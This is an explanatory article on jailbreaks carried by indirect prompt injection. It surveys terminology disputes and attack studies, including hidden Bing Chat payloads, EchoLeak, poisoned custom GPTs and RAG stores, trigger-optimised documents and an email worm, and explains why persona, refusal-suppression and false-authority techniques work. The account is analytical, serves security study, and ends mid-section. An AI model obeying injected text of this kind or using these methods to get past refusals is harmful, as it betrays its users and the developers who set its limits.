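# Jailbreaks delivered through indirect prompt injection

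## What separates a prompt injection from a jailbreak, and when does an attacker need both?

An indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, including assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other content that the model reads for someone else. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to produce content or take actions that its developers trained it to refuse. An injected jailbreak is an indirect prompt injection whose text also contains a jailbreak. The payload is all of the attacker's text as it reaches the model.

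Prompt injection became a public security concern in September 2022, at first as something users did to chatbots. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the indirect form to 2023 and describes it as a reversal in which the user, previously the attacker, becomes the victim. The indirect form also takes the attacker less effort per victim, because one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

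### What the model reads

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for fragments of text. That sequence contains everything the model works from: the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Software around the model labels each stretch of text with a role that marks its source (system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, or a tool). Developers then train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's and tool results carry no authority.

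Models learn the hierarchy in training, but nothing in how they process text enforces it. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a running collection of posts by the developer who coined the term, makes this point about delimiters, the marks that programmers put around untrusted text to set it apart. The delimiters become part of the same list of integers as the rest of the prompt, and Willison got past them in a simple test with text that contained no delimiter.

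Developers separately train the model to decline certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, no matter who makes them. This refusal training often uses human ratings of the model's answers.

Outsiders' text enters the model's input mainly through two designs. In the first, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up passages related to the user's question and adds them to the input before the model answers. Willison describes a harmless accident in which a model in such a system took an instruction from a document, though nobody had attacked it. Someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation of Willison's software and asked it for the meaning of life, and it answered as a self-described witty gerbil. The release notes included a sample prompt that asked a model to play one. A search that ranks passages by similarity always returns something, however poor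 the match, and that prompt was the best match available for this question.

The other design is the agent, a model that works in steps and can use tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write each step as

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

where the model f produces the action aₜ from the user's prompt p, the record Trₜ₋₁ of earlier actions and what came back from them, and the stored memory Mₜ. Anyone who writes a page that the agent opens has written part of Trₜ₋₁. And an agent that follows a stray instruction can send mail or delete a file, where the gerbil could only talk.

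### Who may instruct, and what may be done

A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them, though the instructions themselves may be ordinary. A jailbreak gets a model to do something it is not allowed to do, and the person asking may be fully entitled to use the model.

The two rules combine to give four cases. A permitted task is one the model would carry out if its own user asked, such as sending an email. A forbidden task is one it would refuse even if its user asked.

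| | Permitted task | Forbidden task |
|---|---|---|
| **Text from the user** | Ordinary use | Jailbreak |
| **Text from a third party** | Indirect prompt injection; no jailbreak needed | Injected jailbreak |

For the lower left cell, Willison imagines a personal assistant that reads its owner's mail. A stranger's email asks the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The owner could make the same request in good faith, and the assistant would be useless if it refused, so the only problem with the instruction is that a stranger wrote it. In the lower right cell, the stranger's email asks for something the assistant would refuse even from its owner, so the model has two independent reasons to decline, the source of the request and its content.

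The upper left cell has an exception. Suppose a customer tells a company's service agent to set aside its instructions and explain the firm's pricing algorithm. The request is not dangerous, and an internal auditor might make it legitimately, but it overrides the developer, who outranks the customer. Siu and colleagues call this direct prompt injection. The border between the columns also varies by model, because refusal training only approximates the set of tasks that developers want a model to refuse.

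### The dispute over terms

Security writers agree that prompt injection and jailbreaking can occur together, but they disagree about how the two terms relate. Some of that disagreement affects what people buy and build.

In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) argues for keeping the two terms strictly apart. He defines prompt injection as a class of attacks that target applications by joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the models themselves. If an application never joins trusted and untrusted text, prompt injection is impossible. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

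Willison insists on the distinction because the stakes differ. As he saw it in 2024, a jailbreak usually led to an embarrassing screenshot, while the damage from an injection depends on what the application can reach. This ranking fits chatbots better than agents, since a jailbroken agent can act as well as talk. He also warns buyers of security products that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a request for napalm recipes framed as a story about a grandmother, but miss a plainly worded email that asks for sales figures. He concedes that the two attacks overlap a good deal. Developers put many safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat the detectors that guard against injection. In a later piece, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he acknowledges that many people now take "prompt injection" to mean tricking a model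 directly.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, takes the opposite view. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection, because it defines injection broadly as manipulating a model through its inputs to alter its behaviour. OWASP published a new edition of its list on 4 August 2026. Its definition, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is about as broad, covering input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Grouping the two has some merit, since both attacks arrive as text through the same channel and a team that keeps a risk register may want one entry for them. But that entry no longer records whose text it was. A writer at Learn Prompting, a site of lessons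 on prompting, has moved towards Willison's view and says that a public discussion with Willison and others changed his mind about how the two relate.

Prompt injections and jailbreaks can have the same goal, so the source of the instruction distinguishes them better than what the attacker wants. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, classify the attacks by goal. In their account, a jailbreak aims to bypass safety guardrails, while an injection has some specific purpose, such as leaking a system prompt or accessing personal data. But they also borrow a definition of injection from Liu and colleagues, in which an application has an instruction prompt X and data d for a task t, and the attacker alters d so that the application performs another task t′ instead. This definition doesn't restrict t′, which could be summarizing the plot of a novel or performing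 a forbidden task. Palit and Woods's own example of direct injection is a command to display offensive language, which would be a jailbreak if classified by goal.

Brodt and colleagues keep the terms distinct and put them in sequence. They treat a hostile prompt as malware, under the name promptware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

- *Initial access* is the prompt injection. It starts when the attacker plants the text and ends once the text is in the model's context.
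- *Privilege escalation* is the jailbreak. A model has no administrator account to seize, so privilege here means its willingness to use abilities that it has but that its training or the system prompt holds back.
- *Reconnaissance* comes after entry, unlike in a conventional intrusion, and the injected prompt itself carries it out.
- *Persistence* means poisoning the system's memory or its document store, so that the attack outlasts the session.
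- *Command and control* gives the attacker a channel for sending fresh instructions.
- *Lateral movement* spreads the attack to other applications or other users.
- *Actions on objective* are what the attacker came for, such as stolen data or an unauthorised transaction.

Attackers can skip or merge stages, or run several at once. According to the paper, initial access may be enough without a jailbreak if the injected instructions ask for something the model would do under benign conditions.

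The scheme is vague about what happens between entry and refusal. A model can hold hostile text in its context without treating it as an order, and none of the seven stages marks the moment when it starts to do so. The stock command to ignore all earlier instructions shows the difficulty, since Brodt and colleagues list it as both an early form of direct injection and an early jailbreaking technique.

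*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an attack into components, whereas Brodt and colleagues divide it into stages. The command to ignore earlier instructions belongs to the context-break, the wording that closes off the trusted instructions so that what follows reads as a new instruction. Privilege escalation is a separate component, and McHugh thinks the literature has used the phrase for two different things. *Alignment bypass* uses methods such as persona games and role-play to defeat refusal training or system-prompt limits when the model would otherwise refuse. *Capability abuse* steers an agent into using permissions it already holds, so there is no refusal to overcome. An attack can involve one, both or neither. The distinction closely matches the columns of the table above, since a third party needs an alignment bypass for a forbidden task but can rely on capability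 abuse alone for a permitted one.

The distinction can still be hard to apply. McHugh describes an authorised test of a company's account-management system, in which several agents passed work to each other. The hostile text was a request, disguised as an approved security diagnostic, for an agent to run a customer lookup with a database attack embedded in it. The attempt succeeded, and McHugh labels the pretext capability abuse. But falsely claiming authority is also a well-known jailbreaking technique. Palit and Woods describe attackers who pose as developers and ask for uncensored answers, supposedly for debugging. The right label depends on whether the agent would have refused the lookup without the pretext, which a tester can check by repeating the attack without it.

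Siu and colleagues give the most exact definitions, but these have a different problem. Let O be the set of objectives that the model may pursue, and o₀ the objective in the user's prompt. A jailbreak occurs when the user asks for something outside the allowed set (o₀ ∉ O). An indirect prompt injection occurs when at least one instruction behind an action aₜ came from an unauthenticated source s (s ∉ S_auth,t) and the action does not serve the user's objective (Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 0). Here Hₐ is an idealised judge that returns 1 for actions that serve the objective and 0 for the rest. The second condition excludes harmless cases, such as a recipe page that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F. The page is an unauthenticated source giving an instruction, but baking is what the user wanted.

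Suppose a user asks for a summary of a page that contains a jailbreak and a forbidden request. The user's objective, a summary, lies inside O, so no jailbreak has taken place under the definition, which assumes that the attacker is an authenticated user. The framework classes the attack only as an indirect prompt injection, like the email about the sales figures. A small repair would be to test whether the injected objective, o′, lies inside O, as Siu and colleagues do for o₀. An injected jailbreak would then be an attempt at an indirect prompt injection with o′ ∉ O, and the two tests would stay independent.

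### When the extra wording pays

An attacker who plants text for a model to find needs three things to happen:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed as an instruction) × P(not refused, given obeyed)

"Obeyed" here means only that the model treats the text as a request to respond to, rather than as material to summarise or quote. The model may still decline the request on its merits. If each probability is conditional on the events to its left, the product follows from the chain rule. This does not require the three events to be independent, and they are not, because the same piece of text has to work for all three.

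Retrieval depends largely on the innocent-looking material around the instructions, such as a bug report, a résumé or a calendar invitation. McHugh calls this material the carrier. It has to be relevant enough to somebody's work for the system to surface it, and he calls a carrier that never comes up in a search a "dud." Obedience depends on whether the model mistakes the source of the instructions. Refusal depends on the task, and it is the only one of the three that a jailbreak is meant to change.

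The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that the injected text is always retrieved. Suppose the model obeys a plainly worded injection 30% of the time and lets a forbidden request through only 2% of the time. Adding a jailbreak raises that 2% to 40%. But jailbreak wording is conspicuous in a document such as an invoice, so the model obeys the injection only 20% of the time instead of 30%.

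| Task | Wording | Obeyed | Not refused | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Plain | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| Forbidden | With jailbreak | 0.20 | 0.40 | 8% |
| Permitted | Plain | 0.30 | 1 | 30% |
| Permitted | With jailbreak | 0.20 | 1 | 20% |

The jailbreak raises the success rate about thirteenfold for the forbidden task but lowers it by a third for the permitted one. The permitted task had no refusal to overcome, so the same wording only made the text easier to recognise as an attack.

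If q and r are the chances of obedience and of non-refusal with plain wording, and q′ and r′ are the same chances with the jailbreak added, the jailbreak helps the attacker when q′r′ > qr. Equivalently, r′/r > q/q′, so the gain against refusals has to exceed the loss in obedience. In the invented case, the gain is a factor of 20 and the loss a factor of 1.5. With the same loss, even a perfect jailbreak (r′ = 1) would help only if r were below two-thirds, meaning that the model refuses the plain request more than a third of the time. So a jailbreak helps an attacker only where the model would otherwise refuse, and if its wording reduces obedience, those refusals have to be fairly common.

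Only experiments can settle how large this tradeoff is in practice, and there may be none. Some wording may raise both chances, as in the research on "role confusion" that Willison describes, where text that imitates the format of a trusted role can override a model's training. But experiments have trouble separating the two chances, because the usual measure is their product. This is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal as the study defines it. A rate of 0.6% might come from a model that rarely follows instructions in documents, or from one that often starts to follow them but then refuses the harmful request, and the two models need different fixes.

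EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), could be exploited without a jailbreak. The attacker sends the victim one long email. As McHugh describes it, the email repeats its instructions under headings on many different topics, a technique called "RAG spraying", so that Copilot is more likely to retrieve some part of it whatever the user asks about. Copilot then uses its existing access to take data from its current context, and the data leaves in the web address of an image, through one of Microsoft's own servers. McHugh classes the attack as primarily capability abuse. Its ingenuity lies in getting the text retrieved and the data out. Copilot ordinarily looks things up in a user's files and writes them into answers, so the attacker did not have to overcome its refusal training.

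## What did the first demonstrations show?

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced and named indirect prompt injection. They tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat within weeks of its launch. Some of the payloads in these first demonstrations also contained jailbreaks.

### Bing Chat and the return of Sydney

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 as a version of GPT-4 connected to its search engine. Users could open the chatbot in a sidebar of the Edge browser and allow it to read the page in the main window. Greshake and colleagues put instructions in an HTML comment, a part of a page's source that browsers don't display. They opened the page from their own disk, to avoid planting anything on the public web, and then chatted with Bing Chat as an ordinary user would.

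Several of the payloads began with a false status report that the usual assistant had failed and an unrestricted one had replaced it. The text then gave the replacement a secret goal. In one test, the goal was to learn the user's real name and work it into a link, so that a click would send the name to the attacker. The tester played a journalist who asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the journalist's plans, job and pen name, and later offered a link to a supposedly exclusive community. The model came up with this conversation itself, following an instruction in the payload to persuade the user without raising suspicion.

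Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* describes a related test in which the sidebar displayed a greeting in a pirate accent and a message that the regular chatbot was offline. Greshake told the outlet that the injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the poisoned page. An attacker could also plant the injection in a comment on someone else's page. Willison, in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, called letting chatbots read arbitrary untrusted text "a huge recipe for trouble".

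The finding most relevant to injected jailbreaks, reported in a footnote, is that Bing ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak into the chat, but the model complied when it read one on a page. If the resulting answer clearly broke the rules, as with a question about making a bomb, Bing deleted it partway through, but the model stayed in character for the questions that followed.

Bing seems to have had one filter on what users typed and another on what the model wrote, but none on the web page. Greshake and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and it is simpler than supposing that the model trusted web pages more than its own user. If it is right, the footnote shows a gap in one product's filters and does not establish whether the model's own refusals were any weaker.

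The footnote gives no counts, and the paper reports no success rates for any of its attacks. Greshake and colleagues explain that long, changing conversations are hard to score, and they leave that work to others. They say their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks took. The paper is good evidence that the attack was possible in early 2023, but not of how reliable it was.

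The rest of the paper covers attacks with a wide range of goals, many of which needed no jailbreak. Greshake and colleagues built mock applications on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and gave them tools that returned prepared content. In one test, an email assistant read a message and forwarded the instructions in it to everyone in the address book. In another, an assistant saved an instruction to its memory and retrieved it after a reset, but the instruction only made it talk like a pirate. Their attempts to influence GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, worked in small examples but much less well in larger applications.

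Greshake and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge and that it was taking action to protect customers.

Two months later, a public web page showed that the problem remained. At the end of April 2023, Cristiano Giardina, an entrepreneur who experiments with AI tools, launched a site called Bring Sydney Back. "Sydney" was Microsoft's internal codename for Bing Chat, and it became the popular name for the chatbot's early, erratic personality, which Microsoft suppressed after some unsettling conversations became public. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen*, a corner of the page held a 160-word prompt that visitors would struggle to see but Bing could read. The prompt presented the person in the chat as a Microsoft developer with ultimate control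 over the chatbot, and it overrode the chatbot's settings. Bing then responded as Sydney, asking Giardina to marry it and talking about wanting to be human.

The site had more than 1,000 visitors in its first 24 hours. The attack stopped working in mid-May, presumably because Microsoft had noticed it. Giardina then got it working again by pasting a prompt into a Word document hosted on Microsoft's own cloud service, so whatever Microsoft had changed did not cover hostile text in a different kind of file. Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot later that year, and these episodes don't show how the current product behaves.

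Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* also describes the site. Giardina's page was both an indirect injection and a jailbreak, since it arrived through content that the model was reading and brought out behaviour that Microsoft had tried to suppress. Both outlets nevertheless contrast indirect injection with jailbreaks, which they assume the user types in. The two articles also describe a demonstration by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, who put instructions in the transcript of a YouTube video. When ChatGPT summarized the video through a plugin, it introduced itself as a genie and told a joke. Unlike Giardina, Rehberger had no refusal to overcome, because ChatGPT would have done that for any user who asked.

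### User, builder or stranger

Visitors to Bring Sydney Back knowingly sought out the jailbroken chatbot. A tweet of 1 May 2023, which TechRadar reproduces, gave them instructions to open the site in Edge, open the sidebar, make sure that it could read the page, and start chatting with Sydney. The same hidden text on a news site would have reached people who were not looking for a jailbroken chatbot.

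So it matters who the attacker is, as well as how the text arrives. Three kinds of attacker appear in the early experiments:

- A *user* attacks a system through their own conversation with it.
- A *builder* writes the application's instructions or chooses the documents that it draws on.
- A *stranger* controls neither the conversation nor the application, only some content that the application may come to read.

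A user who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what they asked for, so they are not a victim, though other people may suffer from what they do with the answer. A builder who sets up a jailbroken chatbot for people who want one has willing customers. A dishonest builder could deceive those customers, but wouldn't need an injection to do it, because builders already have the authority to instruct the model. Users become victims of an injection only when the attack comes from a stranger. In that case, the user has asked for something else, usually hasn't seen the hostile text, and bears the consequences.

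The attack is also harder for a stranger than for a user or a builder, who can make sure that the model sees the payload. A stranger depends on somebody's application retrieving it, so an experiment in which the testers load the documents themselves doesn't test whether a stranger could get the payload to the model.

### Poisoned files in custom chatbots

In early 2024, researchers began to publish success rates for jailbreaks that involved documents. In *PANDORA*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a subscriber sets up with standing instructions and reference files. They built four, one each for adult content, harmful and abusive content, privacy violations, and illegal content.

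They first collected forbidden material from web searches and a language model with few restrictions, then reworded it so that filters would be less likely to catch it. They put each topic in its own file and named the file after the topic, because custom GPTs seemed to choose files by name. Finally, they wrote the standing instructions, which told the model to search the files for every question, never to answer from its own knowledge alone, and to rephrase and extend what it found.

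Deng and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each GPT and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a success if it was relevant to the question and gave comprehensive, detailed instructions or explanations. For comparison, they put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT. Averaged over the four categories, the custom GPTs succeeded 64.3% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4. The plain questions succeeded 3.0% and 1.0% of the time. The results for GPT-4 varied a good deal by category:

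| Category | Plain question to ChatGPT | Custom GPT with poisoned files |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0% | 19% |
| Harmful and abusive | 0% | 23% |
| Privacy | 1% | 56% |
| Illegal | 3% | 41% |
| Average | 1.0% | 34.8% |

The paper is inconsistent about how many tests produced these figures. One passage describes five rounds of the ten prompts, or 50 tests per category, while another describes ten repetitions of each prompt, or 100 tests. The second is more likely, because 50 tests can only produce even percentages and the table contains 19%, 23% and 41%. With 100 independent tests, chance could move a result by up to about ten points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because each category had only ten different prompts, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

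The more serious problem is that the two conditions have very little in common. The plain question came with no jailbreak. The custom GPT had standing instructions written by the attacker, it had forbidden material to copy from, and it received that material through a document. Any of these differences could have produced the higher rate. The instructions alone might account for much of the increase, since they directed the model to rework whatever the files contained instead of writing its own answer.

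The study needed a few more conditions to separate these effects. Pasting the same material and instructions into an ordinary chat would show what delivery through a file adds. Keeping the instructions but uploading harmless files would show what the instructions do by themselves. The paper also claims that its attack beats "direct attacks", but it supports this only for questions asked without a jailbreak, so a fair test would include a well-known jailbreak typed into ChatGPT. Without these comparisons, the study can't show whether a document makes a jailbreak more effective.

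PANDORA also falls outside the definition of an injected jailbreak, because the instructions came from the builder, who is entitled to give them, and the files mainly supplied content. Deng and colleagues showed that a builder could make a chatbot that gives forbidden answers to anyone who opens it. This was a problem for OpenAI, but the people asking the questions would mostly have wanted the answers. OpenAI has since replaced both models in ChatGPT, so the percentages describe custom GPTs as they were in early 2024.

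A few months later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closer to an injected jailbreak in *Poisoned LangChain* by putting the jailbreak wording into the documents themselves. LangChain is a popular toolkit for connecting language models to document collections. Each poisoned document combined a role-play scene, trigger words from everyday questions, a demand that the model repeat what followed, and disguised forbidden content. When a user's question contained the trigger words, the search returned that document. Wang and colleagues claim to be the first to propose an "indirect jailbreak", although Deng and colleagues had already used the term.

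They tested five Chinese models and Meta's Llama 2 on three categories of content:

| Category | Asked directly | With poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement to dangerous behaviour | 15.39% | 88.56% |
| Misuse of chemicals | 12.33% | 79.04% |
| Illegal discrimination | 6.03% | 82.69% |

The results varied widely between models. Llama 2 gave forbidden answers to direct requests most often, with a rate of 57% for chemicals, yet it had the lowest rate of the six in every category when the poisoned documents were used. For chemicals, the documents raised its rate by only ten percentage points. In Xinghuo 3.5, a commercial model from the Chinese company iFlytek, they raised the rate for dangerous behaviour from about 4% to 98.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that weaker models failed to decode the disguised words or couldn't follow the long prompts. If so, a model's ability to follow complicated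 text made it more vulnerable to this attack, even when it was better at refusing direct requests.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, the paper describes ten items per category and 20 rounds, which would be 200 tests for each model and category, so every result should be a multiple of half a percentage point. Many are not, and one model's rate of 0.19% would take more than 500 tests to produce. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Second, the baseline is a bare question, as in PANDORA, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the document from the effect of the role-play and the disguise.

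Wang and colleagues fully controlled the document collection and wrote the built-in prompts that steered the model towards it. They acknowledge that the attack involved direct interaction with a malicious knowledge base, and leave remotely poisoning a legitimate one to future work. The experiment therefore tested an attack by someone who builds the system, although the paper describes an unsuspecting user who happens to type a trigger word. The developers of all six models have since released successors.

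A "success" in either study could be little more than the model repeating forbidden text that the attackers had supplied. This would be of limited use to an attacker who wanted the information, since they would already have it. Repetition is more dangerous when someone else reads the output, such as a person in distress who asks an ordinary question and is encouraged to do something harmful. But for that to happen, an attacker would have to get a document into a system that other people use.

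### Documents planted by strangers

In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) designed an attack for an outsider who can plant one document. Their main example is an assistant that answers questions using the files on a person's computer. The attacker could get a file onto the computer through a spam email or a malicious download, without controlling the machine or knowing what else is on it. If the system draws on the web, the attacker could publish a page or edit Wikipedia.

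The planted document stays dormant until a question contains a trigger, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity. To arrange this, Chaudhari and colleagues exploited how retrieval works. A retriever turns the question and each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and selects the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The attacker adjusts the planted passage p to minimise

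L = (1/n) Σᵢ [sim(p, qᵢ) − sim(p, qᵢ + trigger)]

where q₁ to qₙ are ordinary questions and sim measures the similarity of two embeddings. A low value of L means that the passage looks irrelevant to the questions as they stand but relevant once they include the trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues first tried simply repeating the trigger word in the passage, and the retriever never selected it.

The passage also contains a command and a string of text that makes the model carry it out. A second optimisation finds that string by searching for text that makes the model likely to begin its answer with words the attacker chose. Both searches use the internal workings of the retriever and the model, which an attacker can inspect if the developers have published them. Chaudhari and colleagues report that passages made this way also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose internals are not public.

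Chaudhari and colleagues tried the attack with five goals: making the model refuse to answer, express a biased opinion, reveal the passages it had retrieved, misuse a tool such as email, or insult and threaten the user. The last goal most clearly needed a jailbreak. They call it a "two-fold task", since the payload has to divert the model from the question it was answering and also get past its safety training. These two requirements correspond to obedience and non-refusal, the last two terms of the product in the previous section. The first optimisation handles retrieval.

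Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked a real product, NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, without knowing how it worked internally. They report making it give biased opinions and leak retrieved passages, among other results. Neither necessarily requires a jailbreak, so these results are stronger evidence that a stranger can inject instructions than that injected instructions can jailbreak a model. NVIDIA later renamed the product ChatRTX, and newer models have replaced those the attack targeted.

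In *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) asked how much more an attacker could do to a RAG application after jailbreaking its model. They ran two attacks, each with a different kind of attacker.

In the document-extraction attack, the attacker is a user of a medical question-and-answer chatbot. Each of the attacker's messages starts with a jailbreak that makes the model output whatever documents it has retrieved. The rest is text chosen to place the whole message's embedding near a particular region of the database, so that the retriever returns the documents stored there. Cohen and colleagues repeated this for different regions and recovered between 80% and 99.8% of the database, depending on the set-up. The attacker needs to know which embedding algorithm the application uses, but nothing about the data. The victims are the company that owns the database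 and anyone whose records are in it. No third party planted any text, so these results are for a direct attack and should not count as evidence about injected jailbreaks.

The other attack is a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. A stranger sends an email to someone whose AI assistant stores incoming messages and consults them when it drafts new ones. The email contains a prompt that instructs the assistant to copy the prompt into the message it is drafting and to do something harmful, such as including confidential information about its user. The recipient's assistant then stores that message, and the process can repeat. The first victim only has to receive the email and later use the assistant for a task that leads it to retrieve the email.

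Greshake and colleagues had shown a simpler version in 2023, in which the assistant followed the instructions as soon as the user asked it to check for new mail. Cohen and colleagues made the worm depend on retrieval and studied how well it survived as it passed from one assistant to the next. They describe the models as jailbroken throughout, but an email assistant is permitted to copy text into an email and to use details from stored messages. The worm counts as an injected jailbreak only where the model was forbidden to do these things.

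Cohen and colleagues ran all their demonstrations in a laboratory, using applications they had written themselves and existing research data, including emails from the energy company Enron. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Google, but neither company had a specific product flaw to fix because the researchers had not attacked either company's applications.

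## What changes when a jailbreak arrives in a document instead of a chat message?

People typed the first jailbreaks into chatbots, and most explanations of why jailbreaks work assume a chat. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanations, describing two ways safety training can fail.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chatbot first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing (pretraining), and then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a *competing objectives* failure, a prompt sets these aims against each other, so that to refuse, the model would have to break a harmless-looking instruction or write something that its pretraining makes very unlikely. *Mismatched generalisation* happens when a model understands a request in a form it never learned to refuse, which is possible because pretraining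 includes far more kinds of text than safety training does.

Wei and colleagues built jailbreaks on each principle and then changed the part that was supposed to make them work. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and graded the answers by hand. They counted an on-topic answer as a success even if it was inaccurate.

| Wording added to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
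|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Prescribed eager opening | 22% | 0% |
| Prescribed neutral greeting (control) | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual words of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Several techniques combined | 94% | 81% |

With 32 requests, each answer moves a rate by about three percentage points, so small differences mean little. The two controls are the best evidence for competing objectives, because GPT-4 became much less compliant when the instructions no longer worked against a refusal. The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the encoded requests and gave harmful answers to only 3% of them. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read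 them.

The combined attack did better than each technique alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this kind of result to mismatched generalisation. The hypothesis is that a model trained against each technique separately may still not recognise them when combined.

The developers have since replaced all three models, and Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training details. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and says the causes are poorly understood.

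All of these tests took place in chat. In a document, attacks that exploit competing objectives should work less well. They depend on the model's training to follow instructions, but models trained on the instruction hierarchy learn that tool results carry no authority. The same words should therefore have less force in a tool result, and none if the model only summarises them. Mismatched generalisation may get worse, because a harmful request halfway down a web page is an unfamiliar kind of input if developers take most of their examples of harmful requests from chats. These predictions follow from the theory, but Wei and colleagues did not test them.

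### Persona and role-play

A persona jailbreak tells the model to act as another character, often an AI without restrictions. It relies on competing objectives, since detailed directions for playing the part bring the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its safety training. Some versions also require each answer to begin with the character's name, which makes a refusal in the model's usual voice less likely.

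Personas were common in jailbreaks on the early forums. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted 448 jailbreaks from public sources into ten patterns, five of which involved a persona, an imagined scenario or a simulated AI. Developers responded with training aimed at role-play, and Claude v1.3 seems to have had such training. It refused every harmful request in the role-play tests, but it also refused a harmless one, so it had probably learned to recognise the wording more than the harm. Other techniques still worked on it, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tried succeeded.

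Unlike a chat user, an attacker who plants a jailbreak in a document is not present to restore the persona whenever the model drops it, so it matters more that the persona lasts. It can last, as the Bing Chat tests showed, because the hostile text may remain in the model's context after the first answer.

The form of the claim may need to change as well. A request to pretend makes sense coming from a user, but in a document it could be part of a story or a classroom exercise. The false status reports in the Bing Chat tests, which announced that an unrestricted assistant had taken over, fit better because documents are full of statements of fact. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) puts both versions in the same class of PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text.

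### Refusal suppression and prescribed openings

Refusal suppression bans the phrases that models use to decline. A prescribed opening makes the model start with words that usually come before a helpful answer. Both rely on competing objectives. The model first follows the rule about wording because the rule looks harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, because the answer has already started as a helpful one would.

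A refusal in chat only wastes the attacker's attempt, but a model that refuses a request it found in a document may also tell the user that the document contains something suspicious. Refusal suppression in a document therefore also serves to keep the victim from finding out about the attack. In agents, the same kind of instruction can also remove a safety check. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from a benchmark of hostile web pages, in which the text forbids the agent to ask its user for confirmation.

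A jailbreak that dictates how the model's answer begins is riskier for the attacker in a document than in a chat message, because a user who asked for a summary of a report will notice if the answer starts with an enthusiastic promise to do something else. The risk is lower when the harmful output goes into a tool call the user doesn't see, such as an email or a command.

### Claims of authority or of an authorised test

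Some jailbreaks claim that the request comes from a developer or is part of approved research. Yu and colleagues list research and testing as one of their ten jailbreak patterns, under disguised intent. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classes these claims under competing objectives, because a respectable purpose strengthens the case for helping.

A chat user who attempts a jailbreak already has some authority over the model and is asking for more. Text in a document has none, so the attacker has to persuade the model that someone entitled to give instructions wrote the text, and also justify an exception to the model's usual refusals.

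A jailbreak in a document may claim to be a developer's notice of an authorised test. A well-trained model could reject that claim simply because developer messages should not arrive as tool results. But many real documents do tell agents what to do. A coding agent reads a project's instructions for contributors, and an office assistant reads company policy, so the false notice can look like something the agent is supposed to obey.

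PIAtlas classifies a claim of authority in ordinary prose as social engineering and a forged role label as structural spoofing. Attackers can combine the two. In AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents, one template is worded as a message from the user and placed inside a tag that marks it as a notice to the model.

### Long runs of example dialogues

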